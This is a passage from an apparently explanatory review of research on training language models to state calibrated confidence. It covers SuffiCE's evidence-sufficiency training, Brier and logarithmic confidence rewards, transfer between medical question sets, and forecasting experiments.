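With the same prompt, the untrained 9-billion-parameter Qwen model was overconfident on all three question sets, while the untrained 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and Kimi were underconfident on all three. On MIMIC, Kimi's stated confidence was much better than its untrained A-or-S probability, with a Brier score of 0.131 against 0.219, so part of the problem was how the model was asked for its confidence. The researchers didn't rescale stated confidence. Doing so might have narrowed SuffiCE's lead over it.

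To check whether varied evidence mattered, they also trained the 9-billion-parameter model only on questions with complete evidence, for the same number of steps. It did worse than SuffiCE on every measure. On MuSiQue, its change correlation was 0.53, compared with 0.67 for SuffiCE and 0.39 for rescaling, so the model became somewhat sensitive to missing evidence without training on any examples of it. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of varied evidence, because this model was trained on only one form of each question and repeated the same few examples many times. Adding more questions with complete evidence might also have helped.

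### More paragraphs or the right paragraph

One MuSiQue question asks whom the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia appointed as arbitrator. One paragraph identifies the religion as Islam, a second identifies the first convert as Ali, and a third says that Ali appointed Abu Musa Ashaari. Answering questions like this requires using each fact to find the next.

When the text included the first two supporting paragraphs but not the third, the model was right only 6% of the time. The untrained confidence averaged 0.71, while SuffiCE's was 0.16. The untrained confidence rose with each supporting paragraph, as if having two of the three gave the model a two-thirds chance of being right, but the model's success rate stayed near zero until the last paragraph was included.

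The researchers also compared states that included only two of the three supporting paragraphs. The untrained confidence was similar whichever paragraph was missing, but the success rate was high only when the last paragraph was included. The model could often supply an earlier link from memory. For example, it can presumably recall the main religion of Southeast Asia. SuffiCE's confidence was low without the last paragraph and higher with it.

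Li and colleagues conclude that SuffiCE judges whether the chain of reasoning is complete, but a simpler explanation is possible. The last paragraph contains the answer, so the trained model may have learned to check whether the text mentions the kind of answer the question needs, such as a date or a person appointed to a position. This would work well on MuSiQue but fail if a paragraph gave a plausible date for the wrong event. Adding such paragraphs would be a good way to test this explanation.

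Another measure fits this explanation. It is the correlation between confidence and whether the model could answer, calculated among questions with the same kind of evidence, such as those with only the first two paragraphs. On MuSiQue, the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.26 with SuffiCE, compared with 0.11 to 0.21 after rescaling, so SuffiCE's advantage there came mostly from recognising which paragraphs were present. On the two medical sets, the correlation was 0.43 to 0.63, so the model did learn to distinguish between patients with the same sections in their files.

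### A newborn with a blocked bowel

One MedQA case describes a two-day-old boy who is vomiting bile, has a swollen abdomen and hasn't passed any stool. He has Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray suggests a blockage low in the bowel, but other conditions can cause that too. A biopsy that finds no nerve cells confirms the diagnosis.

| Evidence shown | Success in ten answers | Untrained confidence | SuffiCE |
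|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
| History and examination | 40% | 99% | 47% |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The untrained model's confidence is almost no use here because it is near 100% from the start. SuffiCE's confidence stays around 50% until the biopsy result appears, so a system that required 80% confidence would order the biopsy before giving a diagnosis. SuffiCE's confidence is still 30 points too high with the history alone. It also hardly changes when success rises from two correct answers in ten to four in ten, though a difference that small could be chance.

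For this patient, SuffiCE's target is how often the model names his known diagnosis, but a doctor wants to know how many babies with the same symptoms and X-ray have Hirschsprung disease. If nine in ten do and a model always gives that diagnosis, its success rate is 100% for those nine and 0% for the tenth. Nothing in the files distinguishes the tenth baby, so the right confidence is 90% for all of them. Across enough such patients, the training loss does favour 90%. But even a perfect doctor would have an average squared error of 0.09 on this measure, so some of SuffiCE's remaining error may be unavoidable.

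### When the cases change

In an appendix, Li and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model on one medical set and tested it on the other.

| | Untrained | Trained on the other set | Trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score on MedQA | 0.268 | 0.189 | 0.107 |
| AUROC on MedQA | 0.746 | 0.779 | 0.815 |
| Brier score on MIMIC | 0.124 | 0.167 | 0.098 |
| AUROC on MIMIC | 0.689 | 0.746 | 0.819 |

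Training on either MIMIC or MedQA improved discrimination on the other, so some of what the model learned about useful evidence carried over, but its overall level of confidence did not. The model answers most MIMIC cases correctly, and after training on them it was overconfident on the harder MedQA cases. After training on MedQA, it was underconfident on MIMIC and had a worse Brier score than with no training. Platt scaling fitted to the target dataset beat the transferred training in both cases, with Brier scores of 0.134 on MedQA and 0.110 on MIMIC.

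The level of confidence should be easy to correct afterwards with a few questions whose answers are known. However, both sets are about medical diagnosis, and the paper doesn't test transfer to a very different subject.

The trained confidence also doesn't require a model to have special access to its own knowledge. When the researchers trained Qwen models to predict Kimi's success rates without seeing Kimi's answers, the largest had a Brier score at least as good as Kimi's own on all three sets. Another model can therefore learn a lot about which evidence states are difficult.

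### Rewards for accurate stated confidence

SuffiCE trains a probability that users don't normally see. Other methods train the number a model writes. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty to the usual reward for a right answer. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model states confidence $q$, the reward is

$$R = z-(q-z)^2.$$

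With 90% stated confidence, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating confidence $q = p$, which gives $p^2$. Since $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The bonus for being right is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.24, but it could get zero by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. The same problem occurs even with the bonus if a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier penalty, because the expected reward for the honest answer is then about −0.07.

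*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic reward, which is $\log q$ if the answer is right and $\log(1-q)$ if it is wrong, where $q$ is the model's stated confidence. It fixes the answer before training the confidence, so the model can't gain by changing its answer.

Both methods work well on questions like those used in training. Damani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on questions that need two key paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. The model's ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training that rewards only right answers, and its accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% against 63.0%). The test questions in this comparison seem to have included both key paragraphs, so the results don't show whether confidence fell correctly when paragraphs were missing. Bani-Harouni and colleagues reduced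 a small Llama model's ECE on trivia from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86.

The results on other subjects are weaker. Across six other question sets, the model that Damani and colleagues trained had an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.40 before training and 0.46 after ordinary training. The trivia-trained Llama model's ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical questions but barely changed on common-sense questions, from 0.28 to 0.29. Its AUROC rose on both. As with SuffiCE, discrimination carried over more reliably than the level of confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for another method that averages a model's stated confidence over matching answers. After training, ECE was 9.7 points on familiar kinds of question and 18.2 on unfamiliar ones.

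### Accuracy close to home, consistency elsewhere

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, offer an explanation for the weaker results on new subjects. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered medicine, arithmetic and a range of academic subjects, and the test topics differed from the training topics. For each question, the researchers measured accuracy as the probability the model gave to the right option, and consistency as how strongly its probabilities favoured one option, right or wrong. Sample agreement measures nearly the same thing as consistency.

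The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy was 0.04 for stated confidence before training and 0.73 after training. Part of this gain may come from a change in how confidence was measured, since after training the researchers read it from the models' internal activity instead of asking for a written number.

On new medical topics, the trained confidence of a Qwen model had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Its confidence was high when it strongly favoured an option, whether the option was right or wrong. On multiplication by one-digit numbers, which closely resembled the arithmetic training problems, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on medical or academic questions, their confidence also followed consistency. Across all the test questions, confidence was closer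 to accuracy when the question resembled the training data and closer to consistency when it didn't.

Basing confidence on consistency can be the best strategy available to a model. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the questions where it strongly favours one option, and it can't detect anything that distinguishes the ones it gets wrong. It should give 80% confidence to its answers to all of them. It would be well calibrated, but its confidence would follow consistency more closely than accuracy. If it then strongly favours typical-looking guesses on a new kind of question and is right only 30% of the time, its confidence will still be about 80%.

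Models can probably detect some of the errors they make consistently, although Yax and colleagues suggest that they may be unable to, because a false belief can be indistinguishable from a true one within the model. Tan and colleagues found that asking models whether their answers were true gave some warning of consistent errors, though often only a weak one. The training experiments used small models that answered immediately, and larger models that can reason first might find more of these errors.

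It isn't clear whether SuffiCE trained confidence to follow the evidence or the consistency of the model's answers. When van Buuren removed the text a question depended on, the model's ten answers usually became more varied, so confidence that followed consistency would also have fallen. Li and colleagues could settle this by checking the evidence states where a model gives the same wrong answer ten times. They already have the ten answers for every state, so they wouldn't need new experiments.

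### Private and future facts

Li and colleagues tested SuffiCE only on questions with known answers. In most cases, the decisive evidence existed but they had hidden it. Nobody has tested SuffiCE on an unpublished record or a future event.

Once a future event has happened, its outcome can be used for training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about past events, using only information from before each event. On 965 other questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.186 to 0.165 with either a Brier or a logarithmic reward. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.110 to 0.057 with the Brier reward and to 0.043 with the logarithmic one. AUROC, which measures discrimination, rose only from 0.725 to 0.751 with the Brier reward and to 0.741 with the logarithmic one,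 so the training improved calibration more clearly than discrimination.

Some of this improvement may come from learning how often the answer is "yes". The answer was "yes" for 27.0% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions, and the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the original model. The error could return on questions with a different base rate, as it did between MIMIC and MedQA. However, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that better calibration from training on forecasting carried over to other kinds of question, which is some evidence against this worry.

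None of these forecasting experiments trains a model on the same future event with different evidence. Researchers could do this by removing some of the news articles or using an earlier cutoff date. *FutureWorld* (2026) comes closer to real use, because its agents choose their own searches and receive a Brier reward once the event has happened. But each event has only one outcome, so ten sampled answers can't reveal its probability. If all ten answers are "no" and the event doesn't happen, the success rate is 100%, even if the event had a 40% chance. The training would need many similar events to average out the effect of luck.

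How hard it is to train confidence about private facts depends on the question. A model can learn that its guesses about strangers' birthdays are nearly always wrong without knowing any of the birthdays. Training on public examples with the answers hidden could probably teach this, because the wording is enough to identify the type of question. Whether a particular company paid an invoice on time is harder. Without the bank statement, the right confidence is the base rate for similar companies, which may be 95% or 60%. If a model carried over its success rate from other questions, its confidence would be off by the difference between that rate and the base rate, and someone without access to private payment records couldn't correct it.

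The reason evidence is missing also matters. Li and colleagues hid parts of patients' files according to a fixed plan, so a missing biopsy was not evidence about the patient. In a real hospital, a biopsy may be missing because a doctor saw no need for one, which is evidence about the diagnosis. As with the missing email about the two firms' deal, the right confidence depends on whether anybody looked for the evidence. A model can learn to allow for this only if its training examples include the reason the evidence is missing.
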